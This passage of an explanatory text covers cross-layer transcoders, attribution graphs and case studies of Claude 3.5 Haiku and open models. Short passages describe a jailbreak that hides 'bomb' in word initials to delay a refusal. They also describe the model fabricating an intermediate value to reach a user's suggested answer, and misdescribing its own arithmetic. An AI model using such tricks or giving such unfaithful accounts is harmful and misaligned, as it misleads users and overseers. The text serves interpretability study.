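A skip transcoder adds a linear map from the MLP's input straight to its output, so the latents only have to represent what a linear map can't. The extra path doesn't bring back the problem with neurons, but it isn't divided into interpretable units. A crosscoder reads and reconstructs the activations of several layers, so a single latent can represent something that persists through much of the model. Ameisen and colleagues combined this sharing across layers with the transcoder's task of predicting MLP outputs.

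### The cross-layer transcoder

In the design of Ameisen and colleagues, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ and y_ℓ is the real output of the MLP there, the CLT computes

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ a_1 + D_2→ℓ a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Each layer has one encoder matrix W, but there is a separate decoder matrix D for every pair of layers. Training minimises

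loss = Σ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c ‖Dᵢ‖ aᵢ)

where the first sum runs over layers and the second over all latents. ‖Dᵢ‖ is the length of latent i's decoder directions joined into one long vector, and c is a constant that the researchers choose. The function tanh rises steeply from 0 and then levels off at 1. When the quantity in the brackets is 3, the penalty is already 0.995, and doubling it to 6 adds less than 0.005. The penalty therefore comes close to counting active latents, and puts little pressure on strong ones to shrink.

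Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) produce shorter graphs because their latents can write to many layers. In many transformers the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a model has to keep amplifying information to preserve it. Ordinary transcoders need a new latent for each round of amplification. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from ordinary transcoders contained a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, which the CLT collapsed into latents at layer 1. Collapsing chains this way can also hide steps that the model takes.

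Another drawback is size. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs for an 18-layer research model, which has MLPs in 17 of its layers, and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. With 17 layers, a CLT has 153 decoder matrices where separate transcoders would have 17. These are the figures for the largest CLT on each model:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in all layers | 10 million | 30 million |
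| Reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| L0 | 88 | 235 |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |

### A copy that is exact for one prompt

Substituting the CLT for all the MLPs gives a replacement model, but this model doesn't reproduce the original closely enough to explain a particular answer. Each reconstruction is slightly wrong, and the errors compound as they pass through later layers. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of the test prompts.

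Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they want to study:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. They replace the MLPs with the CLT.
3. They fix the attention patterns at their recorded values. These are the weights that determine how much each token takes from each earlier one.
4. They also fix the normalisation denominators, the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream to keep its scale under control.
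5. At every layer and token, they add a constant vector equal to the MLP's real output minus the CLT's reconstruction.

The copy now has exactly the same activations and logits as the original on this prompt.

Steps 3 and 4 also make it possible to divide up those activations exactly. Attention patterns normally depend nonlinearly on the residual stream, but once they are fixed, an attention head only multiplies vectors by constants and by its own matrices. Dividing by a fixed denominator is also multiplication by a constant. Because the latents have replaced the neurons, the only nonlinear step left is each latent's own threshold. Before that threshold, a latent's reading is the sum of contributions from earlier latents, tokens and error terms. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the gradient methods for SAE latents, which are fast but give only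 approximate effects.

The sum is exact only for the copy and only on this prompt. Another prompt has different attention patterns, denominators and errors, so it needs a new copy. An exact match between the copy and the original model doesn't show that the CLT is good, because the error terms make up for whatever the CLT misses. Even if all the CLT's latents were dead, the copy would still match exactly, because the error terms would supply all of the MLPs' output.

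### Nodes and edges

The attribution graph describes this local copy. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the CLT's errors and the likely next tokens. A latent that is active at two token positions has two nodes, and each layer and position has its own error node. The software of Hanna and colleagues includes enough next tokens to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten.

Edges lead from tokens, latents and errors to latents and outputs. Nothing leads into an error node, so a graph can't explain where an error came from. The edge from a source latent s to a target t has the weight

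A_s→t = a_s · w_s→t

where a_s is the source's activation and w_s→t is the amount that each unit of it adds to the target's reading. To find w, the method adds up every linear route from the source's decoder directions to the target's encoder direction, either along the residual stream or through attention heads. Suppose the source is at an earlier token and two heads carry its information forward. If one contributes 0.3 per unit and the other 0.2, then w is 0.5.

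The software computes all the edges into a target with one backward pass through the frozen model, so the compute needed grows in proportion to the number of active latents. The formula also works with ordinary transcoders, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it that way to models that take images as well as text.

Here is a small example. Latent T has a threshold of 1 and receives input from four nodes:

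| Source | Activation × weight | Edge | Share of the absolute total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent P | 3 × 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Latent Q | 2 × (−0.25) | −0.5 | 0.20 |
| An error node | – | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| A token | – | 0.1 | 0.04 |

The edges sum to 1.5. This is above the threshold, and JumpReLU passes on the full reading, so T is active at 1.5.

The edges add up exactly to T's reading, but because of the threshold, they don't always predict the effect of a change. If P's activation fell from 3 to 1.8, its edge would shrink by 0.6 and T's reading would drop from 1.5 to 0.9. That is below the threshold, so T's output would fall from 1.5 to 0 rather than to 0.9.

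### Influence and pruning

With around a hundred latents active at each token, the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To find the edges that matter for the output, Ameisen and colleagues calculate how much each node influences the output along all paths. They divide the absolute value of each edge by the sum of the absolute values of all edges into the same target, which gives the shares in the last column of the example. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it.

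Suppose the output gets half of its input from T, 0.3 directly from P and 0.2 from another error node. P then influences the output by two paths:

0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6

If P itself gets all of its input from the token in the example, the token has three paths, through T alone, through P alone, and through both:

0.04 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62

The token has the weakest edge into T, but it influences the output more than P does because everything P contributes comes from the token.

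A matrix does this for the whole graph at once. Let A now be the matrix of normalised shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. (The edge weights above also go by the letter A, but they are the raw values.) The entries of A² are the total strengths of all two-step paths, those of A³ the three-step paths, and so on. The influence matrix adds them all up:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

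where I is the identity matrix. Edges only run forwards through the model, so no path is endless and the sum is finite. If there are several output nodes, the method averages the influence on them, weighted by their probabilities. Influence has no sign, since the calculation starts from absolute values. A latent that strongly suppresses the output ranks as high as one that strongly supports it.

The algorithm then prunes the graph. First, it ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total. It then recalculates influence in the smaller graph and scores each edge by multiplying its share by its target's influence. In the example, the edge from P to T scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the edge from the token to T scores 0.02. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring edges that together make up about 98% of the total score.

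Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. The thresholds are arbitrary, as Ameisen and colleagues say, and they greatly affect what a reader sees. For one prompt about an acronym, a node threshold of 95% left 236 nodes, the usual 80% left 55, and 70% left 27.

### Supernodes

Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes, many with similar roles. For example, the 18-layer model completes a prompt ending in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and three latents are active on the word "Digital". They respond to the word in different cases and contexts, but only its first letter matters for this completion, so Ameisen and colleagues combine them into one supernode.

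Supernodes are needed partly because of feature splitting. Researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Since no single latent represents "say 'during'", an explanation has to group several latents into a supernode.

The strength of a connection between two supernodes is the average share of input that the target's latents receive from the source group. The average gives more weight to latents that get more of their input from outside their own group.

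Researchers use their judgement to decide which latents to group together. They may group latents that respond to similar texts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges, depending on what they want to show about the mechanism. Some groups include latents that respond to several unrelated things, as long as one of them is relevant to the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to cluster latents automatically, by their decoder directions or by their place in the graph, but no method produced all the groups they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes another clustering technique to reduce the manual work.

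### Testing a graph by intervention

A finished graph describes the copy, so the researchers test it by changing activations in the original model. In a typical experiment, they set each latent in one supernode to the negative of its value on the prompt. If the graph is right, the supernodes that depend on it should weaken, and the output should change accordingly.

A CLT latent writes to many layers, so adding its changed contribution at each layer while the model runs can count the same effect twice. A change at layer 2 may already cause part of the change that the latent's decoder describes at layer 3. Ameisen and colleagues instead use constrained patching, in which they calculate the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance and hold the MLPs to those values. After that range, the MLPs respond normally, while the attention patterns stay fixed throughout.

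With attention fixed, the edge from P to T depends only on fixed directions and matrices, so turning P down is nearly certain to lower T's reading. Part of the agreement between graph and experiment is therefore almost guaranteed, and the real test is whether the effect continues beyond T as the graph predicts.

Setting latents to zero often changes the output too little, so the researchers have to set them well below zero. They suspect that the latents capture only part of the mechanism and that the rest keeps working when the latents are off.

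### Weights that hold for every prompt

A graph explains one answer. The fixed dot products that Dunefsky and colleagues found between transcoder latents suggest something more ambitious, a single map of connections for all prompts. For a CLT, the prompt-independent weight between a source s and a later target t is

V_st = (sum of s's decoder directions for the layers before t) · (t's encoder direction)

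On any prompt, the edge between two latents at the same token is a_s V_st plus whatever passes through attention.

The trouble with this map is interference. Millions of latents share one residual stream, so their directions overlap, and nearly every pair has some weight between them. That includes pairs that are never active on the same text, whose weight has no effect on anything. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a latent that promotes the names of games, many had no clear relation to games. They also took 1,000 latents and checked their connections against about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest one in a million weights, a significant share of the positive ones joined latents that were never active together. (Some of these pairs might be active together in a larger sample.)

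One remedy is to multiply each weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

E[a_t a_s] / E[a_t] × V_st

where E is the average over a large body of text. Suppose one source has a weight of 2 but is never active with the target, and another has a weight of only 0.5 but is always active at 4 when the target is. The first gets a score of 0 and the second a score of 2. With this ranking, many more of the game latent's connections made sense.

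The correction can give a tiny weight between two latents a high score just because they are often active together. It also misses suppression, because when one latent reliably suppresses another, the two are never active together. It leaves out attention entirely.

The other remedy is to look only at latents active in a narrow domain. For the addition of two numbers below 100, most of the remaining connections were readable. For example, latents for a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 feed latents for a sum ending in 5. But this works because addition is regular enough for the researchers to check every latent on all 10,000 problems. For most subjects, they found the prompt-independent connections hard to understand.

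### Open tools

Most of the computing happens before the first graph is built, when the CLT is trained. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI, and that training one with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours. Anyone with a copy of a trained CLT can then use it on as many prompts as they like.

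Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced circuit-tracer, a free library for building attribution graphs that Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski had developed on a fellowship at the company. The user provides a prompt and chooses a model and a set of existing transcoders, since the library doesn't train them. The library then calculates the graph, prunes it, displays it for labelling and grouping, and carries out interventions. Earlier open software for circuits of latents needed a whole dataset and a measure of performance, and had been used only on models with up to 2 billion parameters. Hanna and colleagues tested circuit-tracer on models with up to 14 billion.

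The library also has low hardware requirements. A model's transcoders are often much larger than the model itself, so the library keeps the decoders on disk and loads them only when needed. This lets Gemma 2 2B run on a processor with 15 gigabytes of memory, which Google's Colab service offers for free. Larger models need up to 40 gigabytes. On Neuronpedia, users can trace Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B in a browser without writing code.

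Training a new CLT has also become easier. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) provides code that trains CLTs, labels their latents and passes them to circuit-tracer. Its example CLT for Llama 3.2 1B has 65,536 latents in each of 16 layers, about a million in total. Training it on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours. Storing the model's activations is faster than recomputing them, but for this run they would fill about 20 terabytes. *CLT-Forge* compresses them to around 4 terabytes by storing the numbers less precisely, which introduces an error of 12.5%.

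A university group could therefore train a CLT for a model of one or two billion parameters, but larger models require much more compute. Among the Gemma 2 models, training a CLT for one between four and five times the size of another took an estimated 18 times the compute, with two and a half times as many latents and three times as much training data.

Ameisen and colleagues took attention patterns as given, but Hanna and colleagues note that other work in 2025 had begun to include attention in the graphs. In 2026 Neuronpedia added graphs from another group, OpenMOSS, that also trace attention. People still have to do much of the labelling and grouping by hand. According to Hanna and colleagues, nobody yet knows how to combine the graphs of many prompts into an account of how a model performs a whole task.

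## What attribution graphs have shown on single prompts

The best-known attribution graphs come from Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku on about ten kinds of task. In each case they labelled and grouped the latents before changing any activations in the original model, so the results couldn't influence the labels. They give most weight to changes in the model's answer, since some changes in other latents are guaranteed.

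### The state between Dallas and Austin

In one branch of the graph for "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas. In another, latents for the word "capital" activate latents that promote naming a capital. Both branches feed latents that promote "Austin".

Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the latents for naming a capital made the model continue with something that wasn't a capital.

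Swapping latents is a more demanding test, because it requires predicting a specific new answer. The researchers built a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas", and found latents for California where the first graph had latents for Texas. When they suppressed the Texas latents on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Swapping in a place other than a US state needed a stronger intervention.

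Swaps also worked across languages. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that the three graphs shared groups of latents for smallness and for opposites. When they replaced the latents for opposites with latents for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. The synonym latents had to be set to about four times their strength on the prompt they came from. The graphs overlapped only partly. Of the 27 latents in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs.

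### A rhyme chosen before the line

In another prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". It continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to choose "rabbit" only when it reached the last word, where the rhyme and the meaning both favour it.

The graph places the choice much earlier, at the line break before the second line. There, latents for the sound of "it" activate latents for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" latents later contribute to the word "like", which sets up a comparison with a rabbit, and to the final word.

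Suppressing the "rabbit" latents at the line break made the model write a different line that led to "habit". The last word also changed when the latents for both words were suppressed and one for "green" was added, but only when this was done at the line break and not at the other token positions tested. Injecting "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems made the model end its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

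The injections show that such latents can determine how a line ends, but not that the model normally uses them this way. The suppression experiment is better evidence that it does, because removing latents that were already active changed the whole line. However, the researchers found latents for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the CLT may have had no latent for the word.

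### Names that switch off a refusal

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku apologises and says it can't find a record of him. In the graph, the apology comes from a group of "can't answer" latents. These are driven partly by latents that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, so declining to answer seems to be the default. Latents for unfamiliar names, such as Batkin's, strengthen this tendency.

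For Michael Jordan, the basketball player, the "can't answer" latents are weak or inactive because latents for known people and known answers suppress them. Graphs normally show only active latents, so a graph for Jordan alone would have left out the "can't answer" latents. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the researchers found them by comparing the two prompts.

When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" latents on the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed those latents on the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical". Activating the latents for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and the interventions that worked needed values far above those on the original prompts. These last two results suggest that the graph had captured only part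 of the mechanism.

The same account explains a mistake that the model makes without any intervention. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it names a famous one that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" latents are weakly active on his name. When the researchers suppressed these latents strongly enough, the model declined to answer, so it had apparently answered because the name was familiar.

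### 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". The graph contains several parallel paths, each computing a different property of the sum, rather than a single procedure that produces 95.

One path computes the last digit of the sum. Latents for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a latent for that combination, which activates latents for a sum ending in 5. The researchers call the middle latent a lookup-table latent because it works like an entry in a memorised addition table.

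Other paths estimate the size of the sum at different levels of precision. In the least precise path, latents for adding a number near 57 feed a latent for adding a number near 36 to one near 60. That latent feeds a latent for a sum near 92.

Together these are enough to determine the sum, because any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the estimates narrow the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, only 95 fits.

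The lookup-table latents are there because of a limit on what one latent can compute. Suppose a latent takes its input directly from the two numbers a and b. Its reading before the threshold is then a sum of separate contributions,

h(a, b) = f(a) + g(b) + constant

and for any such sum,

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same terms. A latent for "the sum is 5" would need readings above its threshold for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. At least one of the readings on the right would then also be above the threshold, although 1 + 3 is 4 and 2 + 4 is 6. No latent can recognise a sum in one step, so the model needs something in between.

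The researchers tested the graph by suppressing one group of latents at a time:

| Latents suppressed | Result |
|---|---|
| The final 6 of 36 | The model answers 98 |
| The final 9 of 59 | The model answers 91 |
| The rough size of either number | The size path weakens, and the last-digit path is unaffected |
| The lookup-table latents for 6 and 9 | The answers spread over a range of about 5 |
| A sum ending in 95 | The answers spread over a wider range |

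Suppressing either final digit disrupted the whole last-digit path but left most of the size path intact, which supports the separation between the paths. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits of the model's answers. With the 6 suppressed, the model answered 98. It may have added the 9 to itself, which gives 18 and a last digit of 8, while the other paths kept the tens digit at 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should leave 6 + 6 and an answer of 92, but the model answered 91.

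Lindsey and colleagues also found the lookup-table latent for 6 and 9 active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The model predicts 1995, which is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the latent with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Because the citation contains no written sum, this is better evidence of a general mechanism than another arithmetic prompt would have been.

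### Labels that were wrong until someone checked every input

Ameisen and colleagues could check the addition latents on all 10,000 sums, and they admit that they had made numerous mistakes when labelling them from text samples alone. For example, they labelled a lookup-table latent for 6 and 9 as a latent for sums ending in 5, because a 5 so often came next. They also had trouble distinguishing latents that estimate size at different levels of precision. They say the problem must be much worse with dozens of slightly different latents for refusing a request. Labels such as "can't answer" may therefore cover several distinct roles.

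### When the model's explanation doesn't match

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had arrived at 95. It described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same kinds of latents as before and did not show this method. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

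A second mismatch involves a harder problem, which includes multiplying the cosine of 23423 by 5. The user says they worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't compute the cosine directly, but writes that the value is about 0.8. In the graph, the 0.8 comes from the user's 4 and the coming multiplication by 5, so the model has divided 4 by 5 to find a value that leads to the suggested answer. Suppressing the latents for 4, for 5 or for the division made 0.8 less likely. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new one.

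A comparison problem required the square root of 0.64, which the model can compute. Its graph showed a real calculation, and a wrong hint from the user did not change the result. The graphs do not explain why the model relied on the hint in one case but not the other. That probably depends on attention, which the method leaves out.

### Counting along a curve

The explanation of how models add may also depend on the tool used to study it. In the joint account of August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence from Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task contain many separate lookup-table latents and no helix. Transcoders learn to preserve the information in the activations but not its geometry, so they can split one smooth shape into separate latents. Ameisen and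 colleagues see the two explanations as complementary, with the rough and precise latents describing parts of the same computation.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to track the number of characters in the current line, although it receives only tokens. The researchers found a family of latents, each active over its own range of character counts. Their directions lie along a curve in a low-dimensional space, and the model's position on the curve represents the count. Attention heads then twist this curve so that comparing it with the line width gives the remaining space.

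Interventions supported this account. The researchers also found character strings that disrupt the count, much as an optical illusion disrupts a judgement of length. As with the circle of weekdays, someone who read only the individual latents would have missed the curve that connects them.

### One prompt in four

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successes from that quarter and call these cases a biased sample. They also judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, and no independent reader checked how many of the graphs made sense.

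The published cases therefore show that Claude 3.5 Haiku contains such mechanisms, but not how common they are. The model may work differently on the other three-quarters of prompts, which produced poor graphs. The successes probably also over-represent behaviour in which attention plays little part in the interesting computation. Even on the prompts that worked, the researchers say they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

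In one published case, the graph explained only part of the model's behavior. The prompt hides the word "bomb" in the initials of four other words and asks how to make one. The model spells out the word, begins to answer, and refuses only when it starts a new sentence. In the graph, the model assembles the word letter by letter without combining the letters into the idea of a bomb. The graph also links the refusal to latents for the start of a sentence. Consistent with that link, telling the model to leave out punctuation made the trick somewhat more effective. But the graph couldn't show why the refusal latents had stayed inactive after the word was complete, and further experiments indicated that the role of the new sentence depended largely on attention.

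### Open models

Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they have tried similar prompts on small open models. According to the joint account, Gemma 2 2B also activates latents for Texas and then latents that promote "Austin", alongside a shortcut from Dallas. The account describes the replicated graphs as generally sensible, with some unreadable parts and missing pieces. In many other cases, error nodes took up so much of the graph that nobody could trace the important paths.

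Some findings were new. Michael Hanna and Aaron Mueller studied how Llama 3.2 1B continues "Because the suspect changed the file". Here "the file" can be the object of "changed" or the subject of a new clause, as in "Because the suspect changed, the file was discarded". They found latents that mark the end of a clause and the subject of a sentence, and changing these latents changed which reading the model's continuation followed.

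The results for rhymes are less clear. To find a rhyme for "bent", models seem to combine latents for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es" with latents for the correct ending. The joint account leaves open whether the models really combine these approximate matches or the transcoder has split one latent into several.

In 2026, Hanna and Ameisen studied planning in the open Qwen3 family of models. They counted a word as planned only if the model represented it in advance and that representation influenced what the model wrote. They report that larger models planned more often. On rhyming couplets, models often picked out a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. The behaviour of Claude 3.5 Haiku on the carrot couplet may therefore not be typical of smaller models.

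### A mechanism that was already known

Most case studies have no correct answer to compare with, but the company Goodfire chose a task with a known answer. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien had studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the end year must be later than the starting year. They found MLP neurons that together promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

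Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a CLT with about 590,000 latents and a graph for the 1711 sentence. The researchers then measured which end years each influential latent promotes, for every possible starting year. They found several latents that favour larger numbers, as expected. But the match with the neurons was loose:

- The latent with the most influence on the answer "18" promotes large numbers almost regardless of the starting year. It would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790.
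- Another affects the end year only if the war began between 1706 and 1714, and a third only if it began in 1711.
- One promotes even numbers after odd ones. It is also active on words such as "and" in "pros and cons", so it may represent contrast in general.
- One works against the task by promoting small numbers, though it ranked 14th of 137 in influence.

Goodfire counts this as a successful replication, since the CLT found relevant latents without the laborious experiments of the earlier study. The CLT also represented a rule that holds for all years partly as a collection of special cases. A sparse dictionary may do this even if the model computes the rule differently. Using a single prompt could also be responsible, because other starting years would have activated other latents. Goodfire reports no interventions, so its study doesn't show whether GPT-2 uses the latents that the CLT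 found.

### Images

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, from February 2026, extends the method to Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images. A separate network turns each picture into 256 image tokens, which enter the language model alongside the text. Labeling a latent that is active on an image token requires knowing which part of the picture the token represents, so the researchers added maps of where the image network attends.

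*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* covers cases including arithmetic in pictures, a mistake about a hand with six fingers, and an association between Mars and the space shuttle. It reports that latents combining a thing's appearance with its meaning appear only in the higher layers. Its interventions are weaker evidence than those on Claude because the researchers ran them on a copy of the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs. They confirm what the copy does, but the original could work differently.

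### From single graphs to many

Reading a graph takes an experienced person one to two hours, which rules out studying thousands of prompts by hand. Probe prompting, a clustering technique, uses fixed rules instead of a human reader. Birardi and Paulo (2026) tested it on Gemma 2 2B with a public CLT in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*.

The program runs each latent in a graph on four or five related prompts and records where it is most active. One latent in the Dallas graph was active on "is", and from that prompt alone it looked like a detector for the word. On the other prompts it was also active on "the" and "as", mostly just before the word "capital", so the program labelled it as promoting "capital". The program then merged latents with the same role and name, sorting 458 of the graph's 1,182 latents into eight groups.

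To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo repeated the swap experiment on a large scale. For each pair of examples, they suppressed the groups for one and amplified those for the other, and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. As a control, they did the same with equally many random latents from the same layers:

| Question | Pairs | Success with labelled groups | Success with random latents |
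|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

A second control, which used the latents with the most influence in the graph regardless of their labels, succeeded on only 4.2% of the pairs of states, so grouping by concept matters, not just the strength of the intervention. Groups made by a person did about as well as the automatic ones, redirecting the answer to Austin for 38 of 49 states, compared with 40. But this test used human labels only for the Austin graph, because nobody had labelled the other 49.

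The success rates are generous because they count a pair as a success if any attempt worked. For each pair, the researchers tried seven combinations of groups and searched for a strength that worked. The random control had a similar search, so the search doesn't explain the gap between the columns. But the rates don't measure how often an intervention chosen in advance would succeed.

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), Zhao and others built an attribution graph for each step of a model's written reasoning. Instead of interpreting the graphs one by one, they measured each graph's structure and trained a classifier on the measurements to separate correct steps from incorrect ones. The measurements predicted errors well, but the patterns that indicated an error differed between kinds of task. In some cases the researchers also corrected an error by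 changing a single latent that the analysis had identified. The prediction alone doesn't require the graphs to be faithful, since even an inaccurate graph may look different when the computation goes wrong. The corrections are better evidence that some of the latents matter.

### What a confirmed case proves

When an intervention changes the answer as the graph predicts, it shows that the latents contribute to the answer on that prompt, but not that they are the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues traced how their 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One path runs from the words "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, while another runs from Jordan's name and promotes basketball. Suppressing either path strongly reduced the score for "basketball" and had less effect on the other path, so a researcher who had found only one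 would have seen the intervention succeed and still missed the other. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel paths on almost every prompt they studied.

An experiment on one prompt also can't establish a general rule. That requires evidence from other prompts, such as the journal citation in the addition case or the 2,450 pairs of states.

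## Tests of whether the graphs match the model

The interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku tested only the parts of each graph that the researchers found interesting. They don't show whether the rest of the graph is right, or whether the transcoders compute things the way the model does, a property Ameisen and colleagues call mechanistic faithfulness. A transcoder can produce the right outputs by a different method from the model's, just as two different algorithms can sort the same list.

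*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026) objects to circuit tracing on the grounds that matching outputs can't distinguish two mechanisms that always produce the same output. A transcoder could therefore match the model's outputs even if its readable parts corresponded to nothing in the model. The objection is strongest when only the final outputs match. Training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is stricter, because the CLT has to match the MLP's output at every layer. Olah (2025) compares this to sorting algorithms in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. If two sorting algorithms had to agree on the contents of memory after every step, they would probably have to be the same algorithm. Researchers also intervene on the original model, which can expose a wrong mechanism.

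### Agreement on the next token

The replacement model for the 18-layer model, which has no error terms, predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of a deliberately hard set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts on which the original model predicted the next token correctly but with a probability below 80%, which excludes tokens that are easy to guess.

Agreement can be much higher on other prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied how language models extract facts from conversations, update a store of them and use them in answers. For Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest model they tested, the replacement agreed with the original on 98.7% of next tokens. Their prompts followed templates, and they kept the attention patterns fixed.

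Even so, high agreement did not mean that the graphs had found latents that mattered. Mao and colleagues set the ten main latents for each task to zero in this small model. For updating the store, this lowered the probability of the model's answer far more than zeroing random latents did. For extracting facts and for answering from them, they detected no difference between zeroing the main latents and zeroing random ones. They conclude that the model has not yet developed circuits for those two tasks. That may well be right, but it could not be inferred from the 98.7% agreement.

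### Predicting the effect of a change

A better test is whether a graph predicts what happens when something in the model changes. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues set each latent in the graph to zero and measured how much the later latents changed. They then compared these effects with the graph's influence values for each pair of latents. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. A latent's influence on the output also predicted the effect of removing it better than its direct edge to the output or its activation did.

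This is good evidence that influence is useful for choosing what to test. But influence has no sign, so the comparison couldn't check whether one latent strengthens or weakens another. Some of the direct effects are also nearly certain to agree when attention is frozen.

A third test covers the local replacement model as a whole. The researchers made the same change in this model and in the original, then compared how their activations responded. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, or 0.6 to 0.8 depending on the kind of change and the layer. A cosine of 0.8 means that even with the best scaling, the replacement model's response misses 36% of the squared length of the original's (1 − 0.8²). The measured error was about 40%.

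The errors then compound from layer to layer, so the direction of the response drifts gradually and its size can become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the sizes diverge because the copy uses fixed normalisation denominators, whereas the original model rescales its activations after the change. Larger CLTs reconstruct the model's activations better but did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, so better reconstruction doesn't necessarily improve the mechanism.

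The case studies could succeed despite these results because they tested coarse predictions. The researchers usually changed a whole supernode at once and checked only whether other supernodes and outputs went up or down. They also tried several ranges of layers for the intervention and used the one with the largest effect. A graph gives far more precise predictions, about the effect of any latent at any layer on any other, and these fail several layers after the intervention.

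### How much of a graph is readable

Two scores measure how much a graph relies on error nodes. Both use the normalised shares from the pruning method, in which the inputs to each node add up to 1. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from tokens and latents instead of error nodes, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. The replacement score traces the output's inputs back to where they start and measures the share that starts at tokens. Influence that starts at an error node does not count towards this score, even if it later passes through readable latents.

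If every node in a chain gets 80% of its input from the node before it and 20% from an error node, the completeness score is 0.8 however long the chain is. The replacement score falls as the chain gets longer, from 0.64 (0.8²) for two steps to 0.41 (0.8⁴) for four.

This explains much of the advantage of CLTs. For one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs from a CLT and from ordinary transcoders, one per layer, with 10 million latents each:

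| | Completeness | Replacement |
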